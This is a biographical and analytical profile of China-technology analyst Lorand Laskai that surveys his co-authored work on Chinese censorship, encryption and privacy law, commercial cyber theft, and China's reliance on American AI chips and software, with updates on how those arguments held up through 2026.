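# Lorand Laskai: Writing on Chinese Technology, Cyber and AI Policy

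## Who is Lorand Laskai, and where has he worked?

Lorand Laskai is an American analyst who wrote about Chinese technology policy in the late 2010s and early 2020s. He covered China's rules on cyberspace and personal data, the dependence of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) on foreign chips and software, and military-civil fusion, the policy of linking the civilian economy with the defence industry. He did research in Beijing, at the Council on Foreign Relations and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and then went to Yale Law School. He wrote many of his longer pieces with a co-author.

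### Career

Laskai earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Swarthmore College in 2013 and later worked in Beijing as lead researcher at Danwei. The date of the degree and the order of the jobs come from *Lorand Laskai*, a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (US-China Commission), which holds hearings and advises Congress. Laskai testified to the commission in 2019. According to CSET's profile, *Lorand Laskai*, Danwei is the research arm of the Financial Times in Beijing. Several later profiles shorten this research post to a job at the Financial Times, which a reader could easily mistake for newspaper reporting.

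He moved from Danwei to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organisation in New York, where he was a research associate in the Asia Studies program. He was there in 2018, when the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, a periodical on Chinese politics and security, published two of his articles on what he then called civil-military fusion. The author note on Jamestown's page, *Lorand Laskai*, lists the Council as his employer. None of the profiles gives start or end dates for either job, so it is unclear how the years from 2013 to 2018 divide between them.

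By April 2019 Laskai was a visiting researcher at CSET, which had opened that year and where he studied China's progress in AI and other emerging technologies. He argued in Foreign Affairs that American restrictions on Chinese technology, including Huawei's products, could push China towards self-reliance. He already had a place to study law at Yale. The US-China Commission and the Hinrich Foundation's profile *Lorand Laskai* both describe him as a visiting researcher at CSET and an incoming J.D. candidate.

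Laskai was a visiting researcher at CSET while studying law at Yale, according to *Lorand Laskai*, his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He also co-edited a series of reports for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on US-China decoupling, the separation of the two countries' technology industries.

The latest dated source on Laskai's career is his profile in ChinaFile, an online magazine, which was last updated on 20 May 2021, when he was still at Yale. Undated author notes are a poor guide to what he did later because organisations seldom update them. CSET describes his time there in the past tense but still calls him an "incoming" law student. DigiChina, the translation project to which he contributed, still lists him as a J.D. candidate. A J.D. normally takes three years, so he has very probably left Yale by now, but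 none of these organisations records a graduation or a later job.

### Net Politics

One of Laskai's earlier pieces on civil-military fusion appeared on Net Politics, the Council on Foreign Relations' blog on cybersecurity, internet governance, digital trade and privacy. Adam Segal, who directed the Council's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, was the blog's lead author at the start. In *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, the Council promised original analysis, pointers to other people's research, and "new voices".

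Guest bloggers wrote eight of the fifteen Net Politics posts that the Council on Foreign Relations lists from 16 August to 11 October 2017. Three regular authors, Segal, Robert Knake and David Fidler, wrote the other seven. The listing gives every guest the byline "Guest Blogger for Net Politics", so anyone looking for a particular guest's work has to open the posts and read the author notes.

*Civil-Military Fusion* has the same anonymous byline, with a note underneath identifying Laskai as a research associate at the Council. A "guest" could therefore be a member of the Council's staff who didn't regularly write for the blog. Such a post is a short commentary in the writer's own name. Being published by the Council probably helped it find readers in Washington but adds little to its value as evidence, so readers have to judge it by the sources it cites.

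### DigiChina

DigiChina publishes English translations of Chinese technology policy documents, with commentary on what they mean and who wanted them. Its editor, Graham Webster, recalled in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that people at think tanks, consultancies and universities started working together to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to readers who had no Chinese. They then approached New America, a Washington think tank, whose Cybersecurity Initiative began hosting the project in 2017. The Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands became a partner, and a Harvard-MIT fund for work on the ethics and governance of AI gave early support.

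China's national AI plan was one of DigiChina's first big translations. The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, had translated it into English by 1 August. The four translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre; Webster, who was then at Yale Law School; Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group; and Elsa Kania, who later wrote with Laskai. They put words they had supplied in square brackets and gave an e-mail address for corrections. More than a year later, Webster changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation" to match the rest of DigiChina's work.

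In the plan, the State Council set targets for three dates:

| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; lead the world in some applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

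Governments and markets elsewhere took notice of the ambition to lead by 2030. The full text also includes a passage of self-criticism a few paragraphs before the targets. In it, the State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, had similar gaps in high-end chips, key equipment and software, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. Laskai later wrote about weaknesses of this kind.

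Alongside the translation, the same four people published *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis that deals in large part with how to interpret a Chinese plan. Creemers likened the document to a list for Santa, with little on how to reach the goals apart from spending money. He thought some of its phrases had no policy purpose and were there to placate parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. But he also thought it a mistake to dismiss the plan as paperwork, since officials use real political capital to draft such a text and considerable resources follow. Triolo and Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and had tied AI to nearly every other programme it ran, and they expected private companies to do most of the leading. Kania took the ambition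 more seriously than Creemers did, and thought China might surpass the United States in AI. She also highlighted the sections on national defence, but doubted that moving AI between civilian and military uses would be straightforward.

So within two weeks English readers had the text and three rather different opinions of it. DigiChina could work faster with shorter documents. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, listed five draft cybersecurity and data rules that Chinese authorities had issued since 21 May that year. DigiChina had translated all five by 20 June, the last within two days of its release.

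By then DigiChina was gradually moving from New America to Stanford. On 6 June 2019, New America announced that the project would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance, which opened the same day (*New America and Stanford Cyber Policy Center Announce Collaboration for DigiChina's Future*, New America, 2019). Ian Wallace, who directed New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, said the project needed a university partner to achieve its potential. In his Stanford interview, given before the 2020 presidential election, Webster still described a partnership with New America and counted more than 40 contributors. DigiChina now lists Stanford alone as its base and the Ford Foundation as its main funder.

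DigiChina still exists in 2026 but publishes much less often. In June the newest item on its home page was the six-month-old *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief written with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence about Chinese open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DigiChina also sent out fewer newsletters, with at least six issues in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025 up to November. This is partly because the kind of work has changed. Webster told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that translation had become "a little less important" and that the project now produced periodic, more in-depth reports on topics such as cross-border data flows.

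### Reading Chinese sources

Laskai's employers published different things, but his work for all of them depended on reading what Chinese officials, scholars and trade journalists write for a Chinese audience. Webster argued for this approach in his Stanford interview, saying that China's political system is opaque but much of the government's thinking is public for anyone who can read it. He was responding to a common claim in Washington that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because it is all secret.

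Laskai used such sources mainly to find out what people in China were worried about. This is useful because an official target shows what the government would like to happen, whereas an engineer who complains in print about imported software is describing a problem at work and has no obvious motive to overstate China's progress. However, a laboratory or ministry that wants money has good reason to exaggerate a gap in China's capabilities, and even a frank policy document does not show whether anyone carried the policy out.

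The approach shows even in how Laskai and his co-authors framed their subjects. The subtitle of an article he wrote with Helen Toner is about Chinese experts who see "stubborn dependencies" in an industry that was doing well in the market. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2021) treated encryption policy as a contest between political control and commercial development, though a foreign reader might have expected only political control to matter.

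### The people Laskai wrote with

Elsa Kania, one of the four translators of the AI plan, was an adjunct fellow at CNAS. She and Laskai wrote *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, which CNAS published on 28 January 2021. They also wrote a shorter version of the argument for the news site Defense One, which lists it under both names in its *Author Archive*. Laskai and Ashley Feng wrote an article for CNAS on US-China technology competition.

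Toner was CSET's director of strategy when Laskai was a visiting researcher there, and later became more widely known as a member of OpenAI's board. Their article, "Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?", appeared in October 2019 in DigiChina's first special report, a collection by 14 specialists. Toner was still contributing to DigiChina in May 2025, when it gathered comments on Chinese leader Xi Jinping's message to the Politburo about AI.

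Laskai worked with Segal, the lead author of Net Politics, on Chinese encryption policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Their 2021 paper updates their earlier work on the subject.

Webster came to DigiChina from Yale Law School, where he had run unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts and former officials. Before that, he reported on the Chinese internet from Beijing for CNET News, according to his profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He and Laskai translated the principles for "responsible" AI that a Chinese government expert committee issued in June 2019. Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America who worked on cybersecurity policy and China's digital economy, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019 on technology competition with China. Sacks and Laskai wrote for Slate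 about Chinese consumers' growing concern for privacy.

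## What has Laskai written about China's cyber, data and AI rules?

Much of Laskai's work on these rules describes how the Chinese state requires technology companies to police their platforms and protect their users, while it keeps its own access to whatever the companies hold. Laskai wrote about this first for censorship, then with Segal for encryption and with Sacks for personal data. Another paper with Segal covers Chinese hacking of foreign companies.

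### Censorship

In *'Nailing Jello to a Wall'*, a chapter in the China Story Yearbook for 2016, Laskai explained how China had managed to control the internet, a task Bill Clinton jokingly compared in 2000 to nailing jello to a wall. Foreign traffic enters the country at a few choke points, where the Ministry of Public Security, with help from the American company Cisco, installed equipment that copies the traffic to government servers and blocks unwanted sites and keywords. But companies do most of the censorship themselves, on their own platforms. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that three video-streaming apps blocked different keywords, though all three blocked the names of their competitors. The differences suggest that no central office was handing out one list.

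The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned executives to reprimand them and in 2015 threatened to close the news portal Sina. Laskai thought rewards usually did more than threats, since the state was bringing millions of potential customers online every year. He also pointed to a clause in the Cybersecurity Law of November 2016 that requires companies to give "technical assistance" on request. He suspected this might mean backdoors, hidden ways around a product's security.

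ChinaFile's *The Future of the Locknet*, a later study of Chinese censorship, agrees with Laskai that the state controls the internet firmly but not completely. It puts more emphasis than Laskai did on physical control of the equipment that carries traffic, and predicts that censorship can only tighten.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the United States and Europe, the debate over it is mostly about privacy and police access. In 2019 Laskai and Segal found that the main motive in China's debate had for years been to help domestic technology firms.

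Their evidence is two decades of rules, several of which officials had to withdraw. A 1999 directive in effect banned foreign encryption products and let inspectors demand source code. After Microsoft and others protested, officials said it covered only products whose core function was encryption, so laptops, phones and browsers were exempt. In 2003 the government ordered every wireless device sold in China to run WAPI, a domestic security standard that foreign manufacturers could install only by working with an approved Chinese vendor. Intel said it would stop shipping its WiFi chip, the US government threatened to bring a case at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped the order.

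Rules for sensitive sectors lasted better. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme of 2007, the authorities grade computer systems from one to five by the risk to national security and social stability, and systems at level three or above must use Chinese encryption algorithms. This requirement covers much of banking, healthcare and education. Businesses and public bodies in China spent almost $60 billion on IT in 2010, and an industry group estimated that the scheme applied to between $35 billion and $40 billion of that.

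Laskai and Segal also explained more precisely than Laskai had in the earlier chapter how the state gets access to encrypted data. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to give the police and state security agencies technical support, including decryption, in terrorism investigations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 strengthens the duty to assist, and the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep logs of users' activity for at least six months.

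With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so a messaging company that offers it can't decrypt messages and has little to hand over. No major Chinese messaging platform had adopted it by 2019. Companies could still encrypt data if they left a backdoor or kept a spare key in escrow. Foreign companies adapted too. In 2018 Apple announced that it would move Chinese users' iCloud data to a division of China Telecom, and later that the encryption keys would also go to China. Apple's iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, but it stored messages on iCloud by default, which gave the authorities a way around the encryption.

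Laskai and Segal made forecasts but no recommendations. They expected foreign companies to win only marginal concessions and to lose influence. Two years later they had to revise part of this, because the Encryption Law, in force from January 2020, let foreign firms sell encryption products in China for the first time. They called the liberalisation unexpected, although they had reported in 2019 that foreign analysts expected the law to lighten the burden. Presumably they were surprised by how far it went. They argued that officials had come to see protectionism as a failure. In their account, China wanted to lead in blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and couldn't do so without a world-class encryption industry.

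They also listed ways officials could backtrack. Encryption that touched on "national security or the societal public interest" still needed an import permit. Regulators had not settled which companies counted as critical infrastructure, so a cautious buyer would choose a Chinese product. The state also still insisted on access to encrypted data. ChinaFile's later account of officials' influence over businesses fits this last point well. It is less clear how much foreign sellers gained from the opening.

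### Privacy from companies and from the state

Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that regulating the company's use of personal data would put the United States behind China in fields such as AI. Sacks and Laskai responded in Slate that Chinese companies were also facing privacy rules. The article had appeared by February 2019, when the law firm Fox Rothschild (2019) summarised it, and Pacific Standard also ran it as *A Movement for Personal Data Protection From Tech Giants Rises in China*. This was a change of emphasis for Laskai, who had described China as "unconstrained by strict privacy norms" in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 Net Politics post, and thought this helped it commercialise facial recognition quickly.

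Sacks and Laskai cited public anger and official action as evidence. In a China Consumer Association survey, 85 percent of respondents reported a leak of their personal data, and internet users angrily criticized Robin Li, founder of the search company Baidu, for suggesting that Chinese people would trade privacy for convenience. A national standard on personal information took effect in May 2018. It wasn't binding, but in January 2019 an auditor linked to the industry ministry published a list of 14 apps that had collected too much data, and four regulators announced that they would examine 1,000 more.

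The official action is stronger evidence than the survey, because a survey about leaks measures how many people have suffered one, not how much privacy they would give up for a useful app. Fortune (2019), discussing the Slate article that August, still considered it broadly true that Chinese consumers gave up privacy more readily than Western ones, but described their attitudes as complicated and changing fast.

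China's government can protect privacy and carry on with surveillance because consent and deletion rules limit what companies may do with users' data, while other rules, sometimes in the same law, set out what companies must do for the state. The e-commerce law requires companies to delete user data but also to retain data for national security investigations. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to ask for consent before they collect personal information. It also gives the government new powers to demand that information, and users cannot refuse a demand from the police.

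The two sets of rules sometimes conflict. After two users of the ride-hailing app Didi were murdered, the company resisted giving data to the police, citing privacy. The rules also required Didi to connect its database of users, drivers and routes to a government monitoring platform, which it had failed to do. Chinese scholars then debated whether such real-time access broke the Cybersecurity Law's consent requirements.

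The prediction has held up. In 2021 China passed a national privacy law that closely resembles Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, including requirements to collect as little data as possible and to obtain consent first. The Benton Institute's *China Passes One of the World's Strictest Data Privacy Laws* describes it as a curb on technology companies that is unlikely to limit state surveillance. In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) thought that the usual explanations for such laws (the digital economy, global influence and national security) did not fully account for China's turn to privacy, even together. Public anger of the kind Sacks and Laskai described could also help explain it.

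Public anger is hard to gauge in China, though. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributed the quietness of the debate to "control, not consent". The same control affects complaints about privacy. State media reported the outrage at Baidu, so officials evidently tolerated criticism of a company, but that outrage doesn't show how people feel about state surveillance.

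Laskai doesn't seem to have written for DigiChina about cross-border data, algorithms or the digital yuan. His DigiChina profile has topic tags for all three, but Webster's profile there has the same list of tags.

### The AI plan and the 2019 principles

In his 2017 post, Laskai read the national AI plan mainly as a signal to officials of the leadership's priorities, since it contained few concrete steps. Ministries, cities and companies were already investing in AI, and he thought the plan existed partly because the Ministry of Science and Technology wanted its authority back, much as Triolo and Webster had thought. He worried that another layer of bureaucracy would hurt research, and he expected the more spectacular ideas to be dropped. He thought the plan might still work because AI, like electricity, would need a long and expensive public effort to spread through an economy.

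The leadership's interest did last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 China's "Go-Go Era", when investment was heavy, regulation was minimal and local governments rushed out AI policies. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a broad range of tasks, went from a long-term research prospect in the 2017 plan to an explicit policy goal by 2025.

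Chinese experts and companies began writing ethical guidelines towards the end of that lightly regulated period. On 17 June 2019, a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for "responsible AI". DigiChina published an English version, New America's *Translation* (2019), the same day. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy in several countries, cites the English version as the work of Laskai and Webster.

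The translators' introduction is short and offers no verdict on the principles. They reported that the ministry had set up the committee in March, that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired it, and that its seven members included people from the retailer JD.com and the AI company Megvii. They added that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had reportedly sent in recommendations. The principles themselves are the committee's:

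| Principle | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves human well-being, respects human rights and is not misused |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; no bias in data, algorithms or products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Greener development, smaller regional gaps, no data or platform monopolies |
| Respect privacy | Limits on the use of personal information; ways to give and withdraw authorisation |
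| Secure/safe and controllable | Transparent, explainable, reliable systems that resist tampering |
| Shared responsibility | Accountability for developers, users and beneficiaries; notice of possible risks |
| Open collaboration | International dialogue that respects each country's own principles |
| Agile governance | Early action on risks, and research on those from more advanced AI |

On safety, the committee wanted AI systems to become more controllable over time and "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability and traceability. It set no deadline, test or penalty. The translators wrote "secure/safe" because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings. In their encryption paper, Laskai and Segal had described "secure and controllable" technology as a policy for protecting China from foreign spying, whereas the AI committee was writing about how AI systems behave. The privacy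 principle addresses theft and other illegal uses of personal information, so it does not restrict lawful access by the state.

The think tank MERICS described the principles as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. But *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* pointed out that they had no legal force, and that the same was true of such guidelines elsewhere. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology posted more formal draft measures on AI ethics, based on China's law on scientific and technological progress (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026)). The ministry and other departments issued trial measures in April 2026.

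Laskai appears to have published nothing on AI safety in the sense of accidents, loss of human control or catastrophic risk. He only translated the committee's sentence about increasingly advanced AI, so it is not evidence of his own view. In early 2019 DigiChina gathered comments on a Chinese government think tank's paper about AI security in *Online Symposium*. Kania, Triolo and Stix took part, but Laskai did not. Kania noted that the think tank counted threats to China's political system among the risks and saw AI as a useful tool for censorship. A Chinese text on "AI security" may therefore have different aims from a Western one on AI safety.

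### Commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, for commercial advantage. The promise didn't cover espionage for national security, which American officials regarded as legitimate for every state. It was unclear whether it protected defence contractors and makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, because a government could say that it had hacked them for security reasons.

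In *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper from about the end of 2018, Segal and Laskai asked why the hacking had resumed and what Washington should do. In February 2013, the security company FireEye counted sixty network compromises by the Chinese groups it tracked. By May 2016, it counted fewer than ten. These counts include only intrusions that somebody detected and disclosed. Several security firms then reported new attacks on American companies, and in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement. Segal and Laskai acknowledged that the hackers might have become harder to trace, and that the decline seemed to have begun before the agreement.

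They offered two explanations. China may never have meant to stop. It was already moving espionage from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and the agreement let it take diplomatic credit for a lull that was coming anyway. Or China may have kept the promise while it was useful and dropped it once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment restrictions. Better relations might reduce the hacking in the second case but hardly in the first. The authors did not choose, and their recommendations make sense either way:

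- Washington should name the hackers jointly with allies and follow up with sanctions, as it had begun to do with Russia.
- It should punish the companies that profit from stolen technology, because indicted hackers will almost never stand trial.
- It should warn small technology firms and declassify enough information to make the warnings credible. Companies could also plant fake data on their networks to confuse thieves.

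Segal and Laskai wrote that Chinese leaders embraced the distinction between commercial and security espionage, but that acceptance did not last. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal (2022) told the US-China Commission that the two governments disagreed about whether industrial espionage by hacking was legitimate.

Hacking is also only part of the problem. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) described a Chinese campaign that combines cyber intrusions with recruited insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. He judged insiders the most damaging route, and the 2015 agreement would not have stopped insiders even if China had kept it. Segal and Laskai's own example of a useful penalty was an American export ban on a Chinese chipmaker accused of recruiting people to steal information from the American chipmaker Micron.

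## Did Laskai think China could build AI without American technology?

In 2019 Laskai thought that China could not yet build advanced AI without American software and chips, but that it would be more likely to learn how if Washington cut it off. He and Toner described this dependence in DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* They began with a December 2018 award ceremony in Suzhou, where China's leading AI scientists mostly wanted to talk about the country's weaknesses in the field.

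### Software

A deep learning framework is software for designing and training neural networks without writing out all the mathematics. In 2019 the two dominant frameworks were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Baidu offered a Chinese alternative, PaddlePaddle, but it trailed them by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reliable usage figures were hard to find, so Laskai and Toner also looked at informal signs, such as a Chinese online discussion of frameworks in which only PaddlePaddle's official account defended the software.

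A gap like this tends to last because researchers want the framework their collaborators use, and a framework with many users usually gets better maintenance, which attracts more users. Laskai and Toner found it hard to imagine China reaching the "world-leading" level that the State Council wanted by 2030 while its researchers relied on American software. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, cited their argument as a reason to doubt that a Chinese laboratory's own framework and code-sharing site would achieve much.

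The argument has held up well for MindSpore, the framework Huawei announced in August 2019. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published in July 2025, reports that a search of Gitee, a Chinese rival to GitHub, returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for TensorFlow and PyTorch. PaddlePaddle had done better and was fairly widely used in Chinese industry.

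But the dependence has done less harm than some people in China feared. Laskai and Toner quoted a post from a popular WeChat account that called American frameworks "traps" that could "suffocate" Chinese AI. TensorFlow and PyTorch are open source under very permissive licences, and MERICS thought the US government probably couldn't cut China off from them. Huawei writes extensions so that its chips work with both.

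CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, has turned out to be a bigger obstacle, but Laskai and Toner did not discuss it. Developers have written most AI models with CUDA, so switching to another company's chips is expensive. Huawei's alternative, CANN, still crashed often in 2025.

### Chips

Training a neural network means setting its parameters from data, which takes an enormous number of parallel calculations. Running the finished network, called inference, is less demanding, and in 2019 most Chinese AI chips did only inference. For training, researchers everywhere relied on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that came mainly from Nvidia. The Chinese AI company SenseTime had 14,000 GPUs in its supercomputing centre. Laskai and Toner expected other kinds of chip from Google, Intel and Xilinx to reduce Nvidia's importance over time, but none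 of these competitors was Chinese.

China's chip start-ups also relied on American technology. DeePhi Tech built its deep learning processors on Xilinx's field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. When Xilinx bought DeePhi in 2018, many Chinese internet users said their government should have stepped in. The technology blogger Sun Yongjie pointed out that without Xilinx's platform DeePhi would be "completely cut off from all sustenance". Horizon Robotics, often billed as the "Intel of China", had built its main processor on Intel chips. Most Chinese AI companies licensed their core components, and some paid Western firms to design the chips.

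Chinese chips can now handle inference for a leading Chinese model at scale. DeepSeek runs V4.1 Flash for live users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and users typically waited less than a third of a second for the first token of the answer. Caching helped a lot because the system had already processed most of the input. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told Science and Technology Daily (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that inference is easier to move to a particular chip because the model's parameters hardly change. Zhong also thought the move could free high-end chips for developing the next models, in which case Huawei's inference chips would indirectly help with training.

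Training on Chinese chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Chinese chips have since begun to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. The sharp division Laskai and Toner described has therefore weakened, though Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

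### Does China need its own foundations?

The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* that the great breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened. What mattered in the "age of implementation" was applying it, and he thought Chinese companies did that very well.

Laskai and Toner answered that progress in AI rarely divides into breakthroughs and applications. The basic ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s, and the experiments that started the boom in 2011 and 2012 were somewhere between a breakthrough and a minor tweak. They expected many more advances of this size, and noted that recent ones in image generation, strategy games and language had come from labs that did fundamental research.

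They thought China was weak at such research. Deep learning researchers could usually name only one significant recent contribution from a laboratory in China, a 2015 paper on "residual networks", and that laboratory belonged to Microsoft. The paper's lead author had since moved to Facebook in California. By one estimate, almost three-quarters of the AI researchers China trained ended up abroad. Good researchers want to work with other good researchers, so high salaries alone couldn't easily bring them back. Investors made things worse by favoring products that would sell quickly, such as financial and surveillance technology, over foundational components.

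This is now the most dated part of the article. According to research that MERICS cites, 28 percent of elite Chinese AI researchers were working in China in 2022, up from 11 percent in 2019. China also produced about 40 percent of highly cited AI papers in 2021, and its share had passed the American share as early as 2016. Laskai and Toner used a different measure, "citation impact", on which China was still well behind. The two measures can differ because a country that publishes many papers can produce a large share of the highly cited ones even if its papers are cited little on average.

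Chinese models have also caught up a lot. DeepSeek's R1 was sixth on a popular chatbot ranking in March 2025, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier of global AI model development. Lee was right that a Chinese company could get this far on foreign foundations, since DeepSeek says it trained R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. But DeepSeek also combined known techniques in ways that greatly reduced the computing power needed, and then published its methods. That is much closer to the intermediate kind of advance Laskai and Toner had in mind than to simple application.

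### ZTE, Huawei and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which American firms may not export certain items without a special licence. According to Laskai and Toner, the department added the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. It added Huawei and nearly 70 affiliates in May 2019, as TechCentral's *Trump's Huawei attack is a grave mistake* (2019) reported. The Huawei listing was not a complete ban. Two months later, TechCentral reported that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had promised to grant licences where there was no threat to national security.

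The ZTE case frightened people outside telecommunications. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned national legislators that the AI industry could face its own "ZTE moment". Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, said that companies without core technologies were "building roofs on other people's walls". Earlier campaigns for homegrown technology had produced no serious competitor to Windows or Intel's processors, but now industry agreed with the government. Laskai and Toner concluded that China's chances might depend more on the United States than on China. If Washington closed off its AI technology, Chinese researchers would have a reason to build their own platforms, however much money and effort it took.

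Laskai had made this argument at greater length in *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2019 and reprinted by Al Majalla. He argued that decades of state support had achieved little in industries where Chinese customers could buy American technology, and much more where they could not. Chinese developers had worked for decades on a replacement for Windows, but few people wanted one while they could buy Windows. China's space industry, which American sanctions had cut off almost entirely for two decades, had to develop its own technology, and after nearly ten years of work it could make all the microchips its advanced satellites needed. After the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling processors for a Chinese supercomputer in 2015, China took less than a year and a half to build the world's fastest supercomputer with its own processors.

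Laskai argued that blacklisting Huawei would create demand for Chinese components. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had dismissed making everything oneself as "a mentality only for peasants". Now the company had to find Chinese suppliers, and its large orders would give them the practice they lacked. Laskai admitted that these suppliers could not meet Huawei's needs in the short term. Huawei's chip unit still used American design software and relied on foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

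The space and supercomputer examples are less convincing for AI chips. A government can pay almost anything for a small number of specialised chips, but AI companies need hundreds of thousands that are good and cheap enough to compete with those their foreign rivals use. Like Laskai, though, Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, saw China "doubling down" on domestic innovation in response to the restrictions, while looking for other sources of foreign technology.

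### Made in China 2025

A year earlier Laskai had been more worried about China's plans than about American overreaction. *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?*, a Net Politics post from about late March 2018, discussed the industrial plan the State Council approved in 2015. The plan called for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and basic materials by 2025 in industries such as aerospace and telecommunications equipment. Laskai thought such quotas broke World Trade Organization rules and could devastate exporters such as South Korea and Germany.

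He also objected to China acquiring the technology through cyber theft, pressure on foreign firms to share what they knew, and takeovers. In 2016 Fujian Grand Chip tried to buy Aixtron, a German machine maker. Shortly before, another company from Fujian had cancelled a critical order with Aixtron on dubious grounds, making Aixtron's share price fall sharply. A semiconductor fund controlled by Beijing had invested in both Chinese companies. Laskai called this kind of evidence circumstantial, but thought it showed how the state could coordinate investment abroad.

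Laskai agreed with Trump that trade with China should be reciprocal, but disagreed with steel tariffs that also hit American allies. He wanted the United States to vet Chinese investment more carefully, bring a case at the World Trade Organization, rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and spend more on education and basic science.

His advice in 2018 and his warning in 2019 are compatible. Vetting investment makes it harder for Chinese companies to buy American technology firms, but they can still buy American chips, so they have little reason to switch to Chinese ones. An export ban gives them that reason. His view of the plan's chances did change. In 2018 he took seriously the possibility that state policy would remake global supply chains, but by 2019 he thought that two American blacklistings might have done more for self-reliance than a decade of such policy.

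### China's computing power in 2026

Huawei now makes AI chips in large numbers, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 they will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
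| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

These figures are for theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

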